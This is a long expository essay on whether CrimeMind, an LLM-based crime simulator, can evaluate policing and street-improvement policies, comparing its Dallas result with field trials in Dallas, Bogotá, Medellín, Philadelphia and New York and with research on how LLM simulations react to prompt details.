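Without the extra patrol, there is a robbery on twenty evenings, and the patrol would have prevented it on eight of them. A city reviewing one of these robberies can conclude that the patrol would probably not have prevented it, though there was a fair chance (0.40) that it would have. With the patrol, 88 evenings are quiet, and eight of those would otherwise have had a robbery. The probability that the patrol prevented a robbery on a given quiet evening is therefore only 0.09, so a quiet evening doesn't prove that the patrol worked. About ten out of eleven such evenings would have been quiet without it.

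The names are easy to misread because X = 1 stands for the absence of the patrol. Goyal and colleagues recommend PS to a designer who wants to know whether an intervention will work reliably, but here PS measures whether the patrol's absence is enough to bring about a robbery. A chief who wants to know how often a patrol prevents a robbery that would otherwise happen needs the 0.40. For the budget, the plain difference of 0.08 is more useful than either, because it means the city has to pay for a hundred evenings of extra patrols to prevent robberies on eight.

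These formulas require two assumptions. The first, *exogeneity*, means that nothing that influences the outcome also determines who gets the intervention. A researcher who switches the patrol on for one set of runs and off for another satisfies this by design. But the Dallas plan sends simulated officers wherever simulated crime is high, so comparing patrolled with unpatrolled areas within one run would have the same problem as real police data. Only comparing complete runs with and without the plan avoids it.

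*Monotonicity* means that the intervention never has the opposite of its intended effect, so here an extra patrol never causes a robbery. This could fail if officers dispersed a group of teenagers who had been keeping robbers away. Klein and colleagues found that even with matched random numbers, a few runs of their HIV simulation had more infections with the prevention programme than without it.

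If monotonicity fails, the formulas give only minimum values. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the full ranges, which in this example are 0.40 to 1.00 for PN and 0.09 to 0.23 for PS. At the upper end, the patrol would prevent the robbery on all twenty evenings that had one and cause a robbery on twelve others. The rates would still be 20% and 12%, even though the patrol's effects on individual evenings would be very different. The uncertainty also matters for blame. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk, which makes PN greater than one half. Leaving out the patrol raises the risk by only two thirds, but without monotonicity PN could still be well above one half.

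The researcher can solve this by counting the evenings in paired runs on which the patrol prevented or caused a robbery, but only if the two runs use matching random numbers. If the runs are independent, chance alone will produce a robbery only in the run without the patrol on 17.6% of evenings (0.20 × 0.88) and only in the run with it on 9.6% (0.80 × 0.12). Counting would then give a PN of 0.88 instead of 0.40 and make it look as if the patrol often causes robberies.

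Suppose matched runs with and without the patrol use the same random number between 0 and 1 for each evening, and a robbery occurs if that number is below 0.20 without the patrol or below 0.12 with it. The patrol can then never cause a robbery. Out of 100 evenings, the expected counts are 12 with a robbery either way, 8 with a robbery only without the patrol, and 80 with no robbery either way. This property, called monotonicity, results from how the program uses its random numbers, so it is not evidence that real patrols never backfire.

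### What control over the patrol leaves out

Researchers can set the number of officers in each run, but comparing runs isolates the patrol's effect only if changing that number in the prompt doesn't also change the kind of person the model simulates. This unintended change is called *user drift*.

Even a clean comparison of simulated runs estimates a policy's effect only within the simulator. Suppose a patrol would reduce the chance of a robbery in the real town from 0.20 to 0.17, but the language-model agents overreact to the number of officers, so the simulated chance falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The simulation would then give a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.40 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of about 0.09, while the true values would be 0.15 and about 0.04.

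The same policy might have a very different effect in another simulator. When Ye and colleagues tried several ways of presenting the persona on four language models, the largest effect on cooperation between two agents ranged from 8 percentage points with the DeepSeek model to 78 with Claude Haiku 4.5. An interval calculated from either model's runs would not have included the effect found with the other.

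Goyal and colleagues consider a simulator good enough if its p0 and p1 are close to the real values for the policy being tested. CrimeMind's match with city crime maps doesn't show that they are close, because the match doesn't depend on the total amount of crime. Two simulators could match Chicago's hotspots equally well, even if an extra patrol prevents one robbery in ten in one simulator and one in two in the other.

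## What happens to crime when patrols increase?

CrimeMind's Dallas experiment kept the number of officers the same and moved patrols from the rest of the city to the areas with the most simulated crime. Crime fell by 34%, which Zeng and colleagues present as evidence that CrimeMind can evaluate policing policies. But the ten arrests at every step could account for most, or perhaps all, of the fall.

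### What the arrests could do on their own

Over 50 steps, the arrests would remove 500 of the 1,000 potential offenders. Zeng and colleagues call this offender removal and don't mention any releases. If the arrests are permanent and come at the end of each step, 1,000 offenders are free in the first step, 990 in the second and 510 in the last. Over the run, offenders get 37,750 chances to commit a crime instead of 50,000, or 24.5% fewer. So even if the patrols did nothing and the arrested offenders were no more active than the others, crime would fall from 7,926 incidents to about 5,980.

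The arrested offenders were more active than the others, at least until their arrest. For the arrests to explain the whole 34% fall, these people would have had to go on committing crimes at about 1.4 times the average rate (34.2 ÷ 24.5). That is quite possible, because an offender who keeps returning to an area with a low safety score repeatedly gets a prompt that favours crime. But some offenders will have reached the top ten by luck, and their rate would have dropped back towards the average anyway. The totals are compatible with a large patrol effect, no effect, or even a small harmful one.

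Crime fell by 49% in the hotspots, where the officers went, and by 18% elsewhere (from 3,813 crimes to 3,117). This difference is only weak evidence of deterrence, because arresting the most active offenders would also reduce crime most in the hotspots. Those offenders probably committed many of their crimes there, and the movement rule kept bringing them back to familiar places.

The 18% fall outside the hotspots is harder to explain, because removing average offenders should have cut crime by about 24.5% everywhere. Perhaps the arrested offenders seldom went to those areas. Or the effect of the arrests may have outweighed an increase in crime there, which could have happened because officers had left or because offenders who held back in a hotspot later robbed somebody elsewhere. So the fall outside the hotspots doesn't rule out displacement.

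### Four runs instead of two

To separate the patrols from the arrests, a researcher needs two more versions of the simulation.

| | No arrests | Ten arrests at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Random patrols | 7,926 crimes | Not reported |
| Patrols sent to high-crime areas | Not reported | 5,218 crimes |

Comparing random and targeted patrols without arrests would measure the effect of moving the officers. Adding arrests to the random patrols would measure the effect of the arrests. A version with both targeted patrols and arrests would show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. It may not, because once arrests have removed half the offenders, the officers have fewer people to deter. Each version would need many runs with paired seeds.

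Another useful comparison would be to arrest ten offenders at random instead of the ten most active, which would show how much the choice of offenders matters. A city considering hiring officers would want a version that adds, say, 100 officers in the hotspots and leaves the other 500 on their random routes. The description of the city's strategy should be identical in every version, because it appears in every offender's prompt.

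Patrol officers sometimes catch robbers nearby, so a version with no arrests would leave out part of what real patrols do. CrimeMind's rule selects people for arrest by how active they are, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention whether an officer must be nearby. A more realistic program would make the chance of arrest after a crime depend on how many officers were in the area.

The 2017 rule-based simulation by Weisburd and colleagues was better designed for this purpose, with four conditions ranging from no police to intensive hotspot patrols. The difference between no police and random patrols measures the effect of having officers at all, and the difference between random and hotspot patrols measures the effect of where they go. The citywide result is more informative than the fall in robbery on the patrolled blocks, because that fall follows almost directly from the simulation's written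 rule.

Testing more than one intensity is especially important with language models because they can overreact, as they did to statements about punishment in Law in Silico. To check whether they also overreact to patrols, a researcher could run Station Road with two, four, six, eight and ten officers. A gradual decline from fourteen robberies to eight would be believable, but a drop from twelve to zero between the runs with four and six officers would suggest a quirk of the model.

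### The real Dallas

Zeng and colleagues say they simulated the "Violent Crime Reduction Plan" that Mayor Eric Johnson introduced in 2020. Dallas has had two plans with that name. The Dallas Police Department (2019) wrote the first at Johnson's request, after violent crime rose about 15% in a year, and dated it 31 December 2019. The department promised to patrol 330-foot squares and to run monthly operations to arrest the 100 highest-priority violent offenders. It aimed to reduce violent crime by 5%. The second plan began in May 2021.

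The date and the focus on repeat offenders suggest that Zeng and colleagues mean the first plan. But they compared their simulated map with crime records from 2021 to 2024, and the second plan was in force for nearly all of that time. Adding the plan to the simulation made the simulated map slightly more like the real one. The share of real hotspots that the simulation found rose from 0.464 to 0.502, and the divergence fell from 0.082 to 0.066. Neither measure depends on the total number of crimes, so the better match doesn't support the 34% fall.

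Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio evaluated the second plan. Two of them, Michael Smith and Rob Tillyer, had helped the police design it, so an independent replication would be welcome. Under the plan's hotspot programme, some small grid squares got "high visibility" policing, with officers parking with their emergency lights on at peak times and patrolling on foot. In others, specialised teams went after repeat violent offenders.

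Smith, Tillyer and Tregle (2024), in *Hot Spots Policing as Part of a City-wide Violent Crime Reduction Strategy*, found that violent crime in the targeted hotspots fell by an average of 11% in the first year. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change in treated places) − (change in untreated places)

If violent crime fell from 100 incidents to 80 in the treated squares and from 100 to 90 in the others, the method would attribute a drop of ten incidents to the police, not twenty. Visible patrols alone and teams that pursued offenders both reduced crime significantly, though the teams did somewhat better. Crime didn't appear to move to adjacent areas. Arrests rose where the teams pursued offenders and fell in the squares with visible patrols, as one would expect if the patrols deterred people.

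The result for the fourth year, from May 2024 to April 2025, depends heavily on the method. Smith, Tillyer and colleagues (2025), in *Dallas Violent Crime Reduction Plan*, report that violent crime in the treated hotspots was 31.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, which is close to CrimeMind's 34%. But the difference-in-differences estimate for the same year was a fall of 4.3%, small enough to be due to chance. The two figures use different baselines. Police also choose hotspots because they have recently had a lot of crime, and crime in some of these places would fall without extra attention.

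One month after treatment ended, violent crime in the treated squares was still 13.4% lower relative to untreated areas, but by the second month it had returned to its earlier level.

CrimeMind's 49% fall in hotspots and the 11% fall in Dallas measure different things. The Dallas evaluation counts violent crimes, whereas CrimeMind's prompt is only about whether an offender will commit "a crime". The Dallas police treated small squares for a month or two at a time, while the simulated officers covered whole census block groups and could move at every step. Those 50 steps aren't tied to the length of a real year. Most importantly, the simulated police removed 1% of all the city's potential offenders again and again until half of them were gone, which no real police force can do.

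A citywide comparison is no easier. Violent street crime in Dallas averaged 22.3% less in the four years after May 2021 than in the three years before, but violence was also falling in many other American cities then. Tregle, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *More than meets the eye*, tried to allow for this by comparing a large Texas city that had two years of hotspot policing with two control cities. Violent crime in the treated city fell significantly and substantially when the policing began. But with only one treated city, the effect of anything else that changed there at the same time would be counted as an effect of the policing.

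### Bogotá's 1,919 streets

In 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to run an experiment on 1,919 street segments, each the length of street between two intersections (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). The city assigned patrols by lottery. For eight months, some segments got twice as much police patrol, some got better city services such as repaired streetlights and rubbish collection, some got both, and some got neither.

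| Treatment | Street segments |
|---|---|
| Extra patrols only | 681 |
| City services only | 126 |
| Both | 75 |
| Neither | 1,037 |

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes the patrols in detail. A typical segment had 92 minutes of police time a day, and the treated ones got another 77. The city hired no extra officers for this. Each patrol area had about 130 segments, and officers nearly doubled their time on two of them. This took so little time from each of the others that the change barely showed in the patrols' location records. The researchers had police crime reports for the whole city. They also surveyed about 24,000 people, in case extra officers changed how many crimes people reported rather than how many happened.

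Choosing streets at random doesn't solve the problem of displacement. If crime moves from a treated street to an untreated one nearby, as it did to Mill Lane, comparing the two is misleading. Blattman and colleagues therefore grouped the untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated one: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. Comparing these groups showed whether crime had risen near the treated streets. Streets too far away to be affected could then serve as controls.

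Neither measure on its own reduced crime significantly on the treated streets. On streets with more crime than about 90% of the sample, the estimated fall was roughly 25% for each measure, but that could also have been due to chance. On the 75 streets that got both, reported crime fell by 57% according to the 2019 version and by 45.6% according to *Micro Places*, a summary of the published paper by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy. Blattman and colleagues warned against relying on this result, because the group was small and happened to have more crime to begin with, and because the estimate varied with the method of analysis.

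The individual spillovers were tiny. Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight* how easily a study can miss them. In his example, a city has 100 hotspots with ten crimes each. The police treat half of the hotspots, and all 500 crimes there move to neighbouring streets. Each treated hotspot has 20 such streets, so each street gains half a crime on average. A study would find a large fall in the hotspots and an increase next door too small to distinguish from chance, even though the city's total crime had not changed.

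Something like this seems to have happened in Bogotá. In the 2019 version, the two measures together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but slight increases on the nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres of the experiment outweighed that reduction. The best estimate for the whole city was about 800 more crimes over the eight months, or 2%. The interval around that estimate included zero, so the experiment doesn't show that patrols increase crime, but the published estimates make a total reduction of more than 2% very unlikely.

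The effects differed by type of crime. Across treated and nearby streets combined, property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. The published version also reports displacement "especially" for property crimes. Tobón also mentioned a fall of about 5% in homicides and sexual assaults, but this evidence is weak because the 2019 version gives the figure as 5% in one place and 1% in another, and the published abstract omits it.

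One explanation is that someone who steals phones for money still wants the money when an officer is standing on the usual corner, and can take a phone around the next one, while two drunk men whom a patrol has kept from fighting may not look for another place to fight. Tobón, in *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*, adds that displacement also depends on whether the good opportunities for crime are all in one place. In Medellín, Colombia, a separate hotspot experiment reduced car theft by about 56% on the patrolled streets, and car theft fell in nearby hotspots too. Tobón's explanation is that car thieves, though also motivated by money, had few profitable places to steal cars, and the police were now in them. The patrols had no direct effect on other crimes.

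CrimeMind could hardly reproduce this pattern. Its prompt doesn't distinguish theft from assault, and its offenders can't move to avoid the police. Its map is also too coarse, because a thief who moves 200 metres may well stay inside the same census block group. The group's total would then be the same whether the patrols had displaced the theft or had no effect.

### What a simulation should get right first

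Bogotá's result is unusual. In one collection of 78 tests of hotspot policing, 62 found noticeable reductions in crime or disorder. Reviews that pool such studies as percentage changes report average reductions of about 10% to 16% in the treated places. Estimated effects are smaller in randomised trials. Many hotspot studies were too small to show whether crime moved elsewhere. According to Blattman and colleagues, the typical study had fewer than 30 hotspots in each group. Of nine larger or better studies they examined, six found that benefits spread to nearby streets and three found that crime moved there.

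A simulation that only adds patrols should be compared with a trial that did the same. The best-known such trial took place in Minneapolis. *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995, reprinted 2026) reports that total crime calls to the police fell by 6% to 13%, and that observers saw disorder half as often in the hotspots with extra patrols as in the others. Extra patrols probably achieve less when a city spreads them over a wide area. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that the benefits grow as patrols concentrate on particular places and times.

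When policing doesn't change, a simulation's hotspots should stay in roughly the same places from month to month. *The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga, 2024) points out that real violence stays concentrated in the same places over long periods. If the simulated hotspots move around by chance, police who arrive at a hotspot's peak will appear to reduce crime that would have fallen anyway. Once the hotspots are stable, the researcher can try to reproduce field results.

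| Where | What happened | What to look for in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Crime calls fell by 6% to 13% in patrolled hotspots | A modest fall from patrols alone, with no scripted arrests |
| Dallas | Violent crime was back to its old level by the second month after treatment | Crime returns soon after the officers leave |
| Medellín | Car theft fell on patrolled streets and in nearby hotspots | A fall without displacement when good targets are few |
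| Bogotá | Property crime moved nearby, and total crime fell by 2% at most | Displacement within 250 metres, and little or no change citywide |

A simulation of Dallas needn't match the results from Bogotá, but a simulation given Bogotá's streets, incomes and patrol times should produce results similar to the real ones when the researcher repeats the lottery. Bogotá is a demanding test because most research on hotspot policing, much of it American, reports that crime falls and that the benefits spread. A language model that just reproduced those findings would predict the wrong result. A model trained on Blattman and colleagues' paper could reproduce the correct result from its training data, so the researcher would also need to test it on a trial published after its training ended.

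## What happens to crime when a street looks different?

Bogotá also repaired streetlights and cleared rubbish on some streets, but this alone had no significant effect on crime. To simulate this in CrimeMind, a researcher has to change the safety score or the written description in the offender's prompt, both of which come from photographs.

### From photograph to score

The photographs date from around 2019, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores them. Its instructions are to act as a Chicago resident trained in public safety and to rate nine features from 1 to 5, including building condition, graffiti, lighting, shopfront protection, foot traffic and signs of police. The model also gives each image an overall score.

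Some of these features are hard to judge from a Street View image. Google's cars photograph streets by day, so the images show lamp posts but not whether the lamps work. A patrol car that happened to be photographed in 2019 can raise the score even if the researcher removes every officer from the simulation.

Averaging the scores over a block group also weakens the effect of any local improvement. Suppose Station Road's block group has forty images averaging 0.50, and the four images of Station Road itself each score 0.3. If the town cleans up the street and their scores rise to 0.7, the block group's average rises only to 0.54. Offenders in the lanes nobody cleaned also get 0.54 in their prompts. A researcher who types 0.7 into the prompt is simulating a clean-up of the whole block group.

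### What thirty images can show

The model's first scores agreed poorly with human judgement. To improve them, Zeng and colleagues had ten people rate the safety of 100 images by ranking three at a time. They used seventy images to revise the model's instructions and thirty to evaluate them. Over several rounds, a stronger model, GPT-4o, was given sample scores and their correlation with the human ratings, and proposed new wording for the instructions. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.79, so the share of the variation in human ratings that the scores account for (the square of the correlation) rose from 18% to 62%.

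If the 0.79 comes from the thirty evaluation images, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90. That is good evidence that the scores follow human ratings of similar images. But thirty images are too few to show that the scores do so equally well in rich and poor areas, or in all four cities, each of which would have only seven or eight images even if they were spread evenly. If the researchers looked at the results for these images when deciding whether to stop revising, the 0.79 is probably a little too high.

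A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. If the model halved all its scores, the correlation would stay the same, but every simulated clean-up would change the score by half as much. The raters compared different streets, and nobody rated the same street before and after an improvement, which is the comparison a policy test needs.

The ten raters agreed very closely. Their reported Cronbach's alpha of 0.99, a measure of consistency, implies a correlation of about 0.93 between two typical raters. That is surprisingly high for something as personal as feeling safe, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

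Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, tested how much models' safety ratings depend on the observer they are told to imagine. They asked four models, including the one CrimeMind uses, to classify street images from 56 cities as safe or unsafe. All four classified more streets as unsafe when told to judge as a woman than as a man. With no observer specified, their answers were closer to those they gave when judging as a man.

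CrimeMind's model also rated too few images unsafe, at 23% compared with 51% in human ratings. It understated the differences between cities too. When the share of images that people rated unsafe was ten percentage points higher in one city than in another, the model's share was only about six points higher. Beneduce and colleagues used much simpler instructions than CrimeMind's, so their scores may be less distorted. If their scores have the same fault, though, cleaning up a bad street will raise its score too little.

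### Three ways to clean up Station Road

A researcher can edit the photograph, the written description or the score.

Editing the photograph tests the most, because CrimeMind derives both the score and the description from it. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, ran the first half of such a test, measuring how edits to a picture change its score. An image-editing model made one change at a time to 50 street scenes in five cities. Another model rejected edits that looked unrealistic, changed the place or spread beyond the intended spot, leaving 177 of the 250 proposed changes. A third model, trained on people's choices between pairs of street photographs, then scored each scene from 0 to 10 before and after the edit. The table shows the types of change with at least eight usable edits.

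| Change to the picture | Usable edits | Average change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint a pedestrian crossing | 15 | +0.77 | +0.26 to +1.26 |
| Add greenery | 32 | +0.65 | +0.24 to +1.07 |
| Repaint lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | +0.05 to +0.93 |
| Clean surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | +0.03 to +0.68 |
| Remove litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to +0.74 |
| Repair lighting | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to +0.17 |
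| Prune trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to +0.45 |

These would be strange priorities for preventing robbery. Fresh paint on a crossing protects pedestrians from cars, but it's hard to see why it would deter a robber. Pruning trees lets people see further along the street, yet it lowered the average score. Tang and Law suspect that the scoring model has learned to associate greenery with safety. They haven't yet had people rate the edited images, so the changes in score may not match how safe people would feel on the street.

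The editing model may also make changes nobody asked for, such as brightening the sky or replacing an old car with a newer one while removing the graffiti. The rejection step should catch some of these changes, but it relies on another model's judgement. A researcher could also make an irrelevant edit, such as changing the colour of a parked car, and see how far the score moves. If it moves as much as it does when the graffiti is removed, the graffiti result is weak evidence that graffiti itself affects the score.

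Editing the description is simpler. The researcher replaces "dim lighting" with "bright lighting" and changes nothing else in the prompt, which tests whether the language model responds to those words. But if the safety score remains 0.3, the prompt now describes a bright street with a poor safety rating, and the result depends on which the model weighs more heavily. Wording such as "newly installed lights" could also suggest that the city is giving the area more attention, which is a different intervention.

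Editing the score gives the researcher the most control, but the result is the hardest to use. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 could mean less graffiti, stronger shop shutters or more police cars, because the score combines all of these. A city couldn't tell from the result which to pay for.

With all three methods, the simulated residents move around as before, because the rule for their movement doesn't depend on how streets look. CrimeMind therefore leaves out the extra witnesses and possible victims that better lighting may bring onto a real street in the evening.

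### The effect written into the prompt

The offender prompt includes the statement that a low score "may encourage crime motivation", so if robberies fall after the score rises, part of the fall may come from the model following the prompt. The scoring instructions contain the same idea, since they give the lowest lighting mark to a street where poor light "encourages crime".

To find out how large a part, a researcher could take a few hundred simulated encounters and run each with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, with and without the sentence about motivation. These results are invented:

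| | Robberies at a score of 0.3 | Robberies at a score of 0.7 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence included | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Sentence removed | 27% | 24% | −3 points |

Here, removing the sentence eliminates three quarters of the effect. The remaining three points could come from the prompt's definition of a zero score as "suitable for crime", so another version of the prompt should describe the number only as "a rating of street photographs from 0 to 1".

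Another useful test would reverse the instruction, so that the prompt says a high score may encourage crime because well-kept streets have richer victims. If robberies then rose with the score, the model would be following whatever it was told. If they still fell, it would be relying on an association from its training data, which would be more interesting, though the association could still be wrong about real offenders. Zeng and colleagues report none of these tests.

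### What greening and lighting did

A safety score measures how safe a place looks to an observer. To reduce crime, a city needs to know how a physical change affects offenders, which can differ greatly from how it affects the place's apparent safety.

Branas, South and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 541 vacant lots in Philadelphia to three groups in *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land*. In one group, contractors cleared the rubbish, planted grass and a few trees, and put up low fences with openings. They only cleaned up the second group and left the third alone. The researchers tracked police records and interviewed 445 people living nearby over a little more than three years.

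Near the greened lots, residents' perception that there was a lot of crime fell by 37%, while crime reported to the police fell by 4%. The 37% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 3% to 59%. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun assaults fell by 10%, more than in the city as a whole, but the fall in perceived crime was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The study's best-known figure, a 29% fall in gun violence in poor neighbourhoods, adjusts for treated lots that deteriorated again and untreated lots that improved. The 10% is a better guide to what a city would get from running the programme, including the lots that don't stay green.

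Branas and colleagues also had ethnographers spend time in two of the neighbourhoods. Drug sellers there chose to work in front of vacant properties because nobody lived there who might call the police. When residents or drug bosses chased them away from an occupied house, they moved down the block to the next empty one. But they did less well on almost deserted blocks, where passing officers could easily spot them. The best place to sell drugs was a block with both empty and occupied houses, so a rule that crime always rises as a street looks worse would be wrong here.

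The best evidence on lighting comes from New York. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, worked with the city on a trial in 80 public housing developments with high crime. A lottery selected half to receive temporary light towers for six months in 2016, and for most of them it also determined the number of towers relative to the development's size. Each tower gave as much light as at least 17 ordinary streetlights.

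Developments that received more light had fewer serious crimes outdoors at night. At the average amount of lighting, the estimated reduction was about 60% within the developments, and 36% when the researchers included the two surrounding blocks in case crime had moved there. Only 11% of serious crime in these developments happened outdoors at night, so a 36% reduction amounts to about 4% of all serious crime.

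These estimates are less certain than they seem because they come from comparing 39 developments that all received lights, and a typical development had only three or four such crimes in six months. Comparing the developments that got lights with those that didn't gives a reduction of 12%, which could easily be due to chance. Chalfin and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the effect because some developments got too few towers to make a difference.

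The city left the towers in place, and *Can Deterrence Persist?* (Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues, 2022) covers the first three years. Serious outdoor crime fell by 45% at night and by 39% during the day, when the lights were off, so the light itself can't be the whole explanation. The towers were tall and ran on diesel, and workers came every day to refuel them, which may have given the impression that the authorities were watching. The daytime drop could also mean that the developments with more towers differed in some other way, but the researchers found no sign of this when they ran the same analysis on the developments without lights.

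Light can also help offenders by making it easier to pick out a victim. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues cite a study of streetlight failures in Chicago, where robberies and car thefts rose on the surrounding blocks rather than on the dark block. A simulation that lowered the safety score of the dark block would probably put the extra crime in the wrong place.

More recent studies cover whole cities, but without assigning the new lights at random. In Philadelphia, which began replacing tens of thousands of streetlights with brighter LEDs in 2023, Penn Today reports a 15% fall in outdoor crime at night and a 21% fall in gun violence. *Illuminating Crime Prevention* found that crime at night also fell in Washington, DC, after a similar programme, mainly because fewer crimes were committed for money. There is therefore reasonable evidence that better lighting reduces crime, even though repairing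 the lights in a picture did not improve the safety score in Tang and Law's pilot.

### Does disorder cause crime?

The idea that a neglected street encourages crime is known as *broken windows theory*, after a 1982 article by James Q. Wilson and George Kelling. On this theory, potential offenders take graffiti and abandoned buildings as signs that nobody is watching and that they will get away with a crime.

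Daniel O'Brien, Chelsea Farrell and Brandon Welsh pooled the results of nearly 300 studies of how disorder affects people's behaviour and health. They found no consistent evidence that disorder makes people more aggressive or leads them to commit crimes (Northeastern University, 2019). Studies that did find this effect tended to have one of two faults. Some ignored income, although poor neighbourhoods often have more of both disorder and crime. Others asked the same residents about disorder and crime, so someone afraid of crime might also notice more litter. When researchers went out and recorded the disorder themselves, the link was weaker.

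Disorder and crime may instead have the same causes. The Office of Justice Programs describes a study of 196 Chicago neighbourhoods that traced both to concentrated poverty in particular. Both were less common where neighbours trusted one another and expected people to step in when something was wrong.

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory*, support the other side. They compared areas of New York and Chicago that were similar on 31 demographic measures, including measures of socioeconomic status, and found more violent crime in those with abandoned buildings. In Chicago, where they had survey data, people also felt less safe in such areas. Comparing similar areas addresses the first of the two faults, but it doesn't establish whether the abandoned buildings or the violence came first, since violence can also drive people out of their homes. Places that attract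 a lot of foot traffic, such as stations, also had more violent crime, whereas CrimeMind's scoring instructions give busy streets the highest mark for safety.

The Philadelphia trial is stronger evidence that restoring a vacant lot reduces crime, but it doesn't settle why. Clearing an overgrown lot removes a hiding place and an escape route, which would matter even to an offender who inferred nothing from the lot's appearance. In CrimeMind, a cleaner street can reduce crime only by changing how the model judges the place, which is close to the disputed mechanism. The simulated residents never step in or call the police, so the simulation can't test the rival explanation.

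## Does changing one fact in a prompt change only that fact?

Suppose the prompt for one run puts four officers on Station Road and the prompt for another puts twelve, with every other line the same. Few streets ever have twelve officers, so a reader would probably infer that the street is dangerous, and a language model may infer the same. The second run would then have both more police and a more dangerous street. If the model generates more robberies on dangerous streets, the comparison will understate how many robberies the patrols prevent, or even suggest that patrols cause them.

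CrimeMind's prompt encourages this inference because it includes a question about whether the number of officers is high or low for the area. The prompt sets other background facts but has no field for recent robberies on the street, which are often why police send officers there.

People make the same kind of inference. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied surveys that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail. Calling a country "a democracy" also changed where respondents thought it was, so a difference in their support for attacking it might have been partly due to geography. Only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any sign that the researchers were aware of the problem.

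The evidence on whether police presence changes how people judge a place is mixed. The British Psychological Society describes a study by van de Veer and colleagues, who edited an officer into photographs of streets. People rated a graffiti-covered alley as safer with the officer there, but a leafy residential street as less safe, perhaps because the officer suggested that something was wrong. In *Disorder affects judgements about a neighbourhood*, police presence did not affect people's judgements.

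### What a price tells a simulated shopper

The clearest demonstration with a language model comes from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025; first posted in 2023), which tested 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product, and asked 991 people similar questions. The people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices and less when the product was cheaper, even excluding the price of zero.

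Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in facts that the prompt left out. When the price of milk was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These are sensible guesses about real shops, but the researchers had changed only the price. The guesses offer a plausible explanation for the odd demand curve, but they don't prove what caused it. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reports the same curve with the more advanced GPT-4o, so it isn't limited to small models.

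Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $4" could describe a price that a shop happens to charge or one that a researcher has set at random. Shoppers may behave differently in the two cases, so no model, however good, can predict both correctly from the same prompt. "Twelve officers are on Station Road" has the same ambiguity. The officers' presence is evidence about the street if they were sent because of a crime wave, but not if they were assigned by lottery.

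### Stating more of the background

Putting the missing facts in the prompt can help, but it can also distort the simulated choices. When Gui and Toubia added the shoppers' age, income and other demographic details, the simulated demand curve improved but still differed from the human one. They then added a competing brand's price of $8.26, which was also Coca-Cola's regular price. The simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competing price, but it determined the simulated shoppers' choices once the prompt mentioned it.

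In another test, Gui and Toubia added personal traits in twelve stages and compared the simulated purchase rates with those of real people. With 14 demographic traits, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. As they added further traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, the error rose to 0.203. They suspect the model gives too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. They tried only one order, though, so which traits they added may matter more than how many.

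A patrol test could have the same problem. If the prompt includes last month's robberies to stop the model from guessing, the model may base its whole decision on them.

### Telling the model about the lottery

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is *unblinding*, which means telling the model how the experiment works. They told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. GPT-4o-mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and the other GPT models they tried improved by 1% to more than 60%. Unblinding also helped after they trained the model on survey answers, reducing the error from 0.134 to 0.113. When they mixed irrelevant Amazon purchase records into the training data, the error was 0.233 without unblinding and 0.120 with it.

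But the new prompt changed more than one fact. It changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, and it added the range of prices, the middle of which was the regular price. Either change could account for some of the improvement.

Some evidence also suggests that models may use a detail even after being told that it is random. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, simulated investors choosing between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompts said that the investor liked or disliked risk and had no colour preference, and that the colours of the funds' brochures had been assigned at random. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, investors who liked risk were 95 percentage points more likely to choose the volatile fund than those who disliked it, averaged over five models.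 Swapping the colours reduced this difference to 69.5 points. Three of the models had large gaps between the two colour arrangements, and telling the models to ignore the colours didn't eliminate those gaps.

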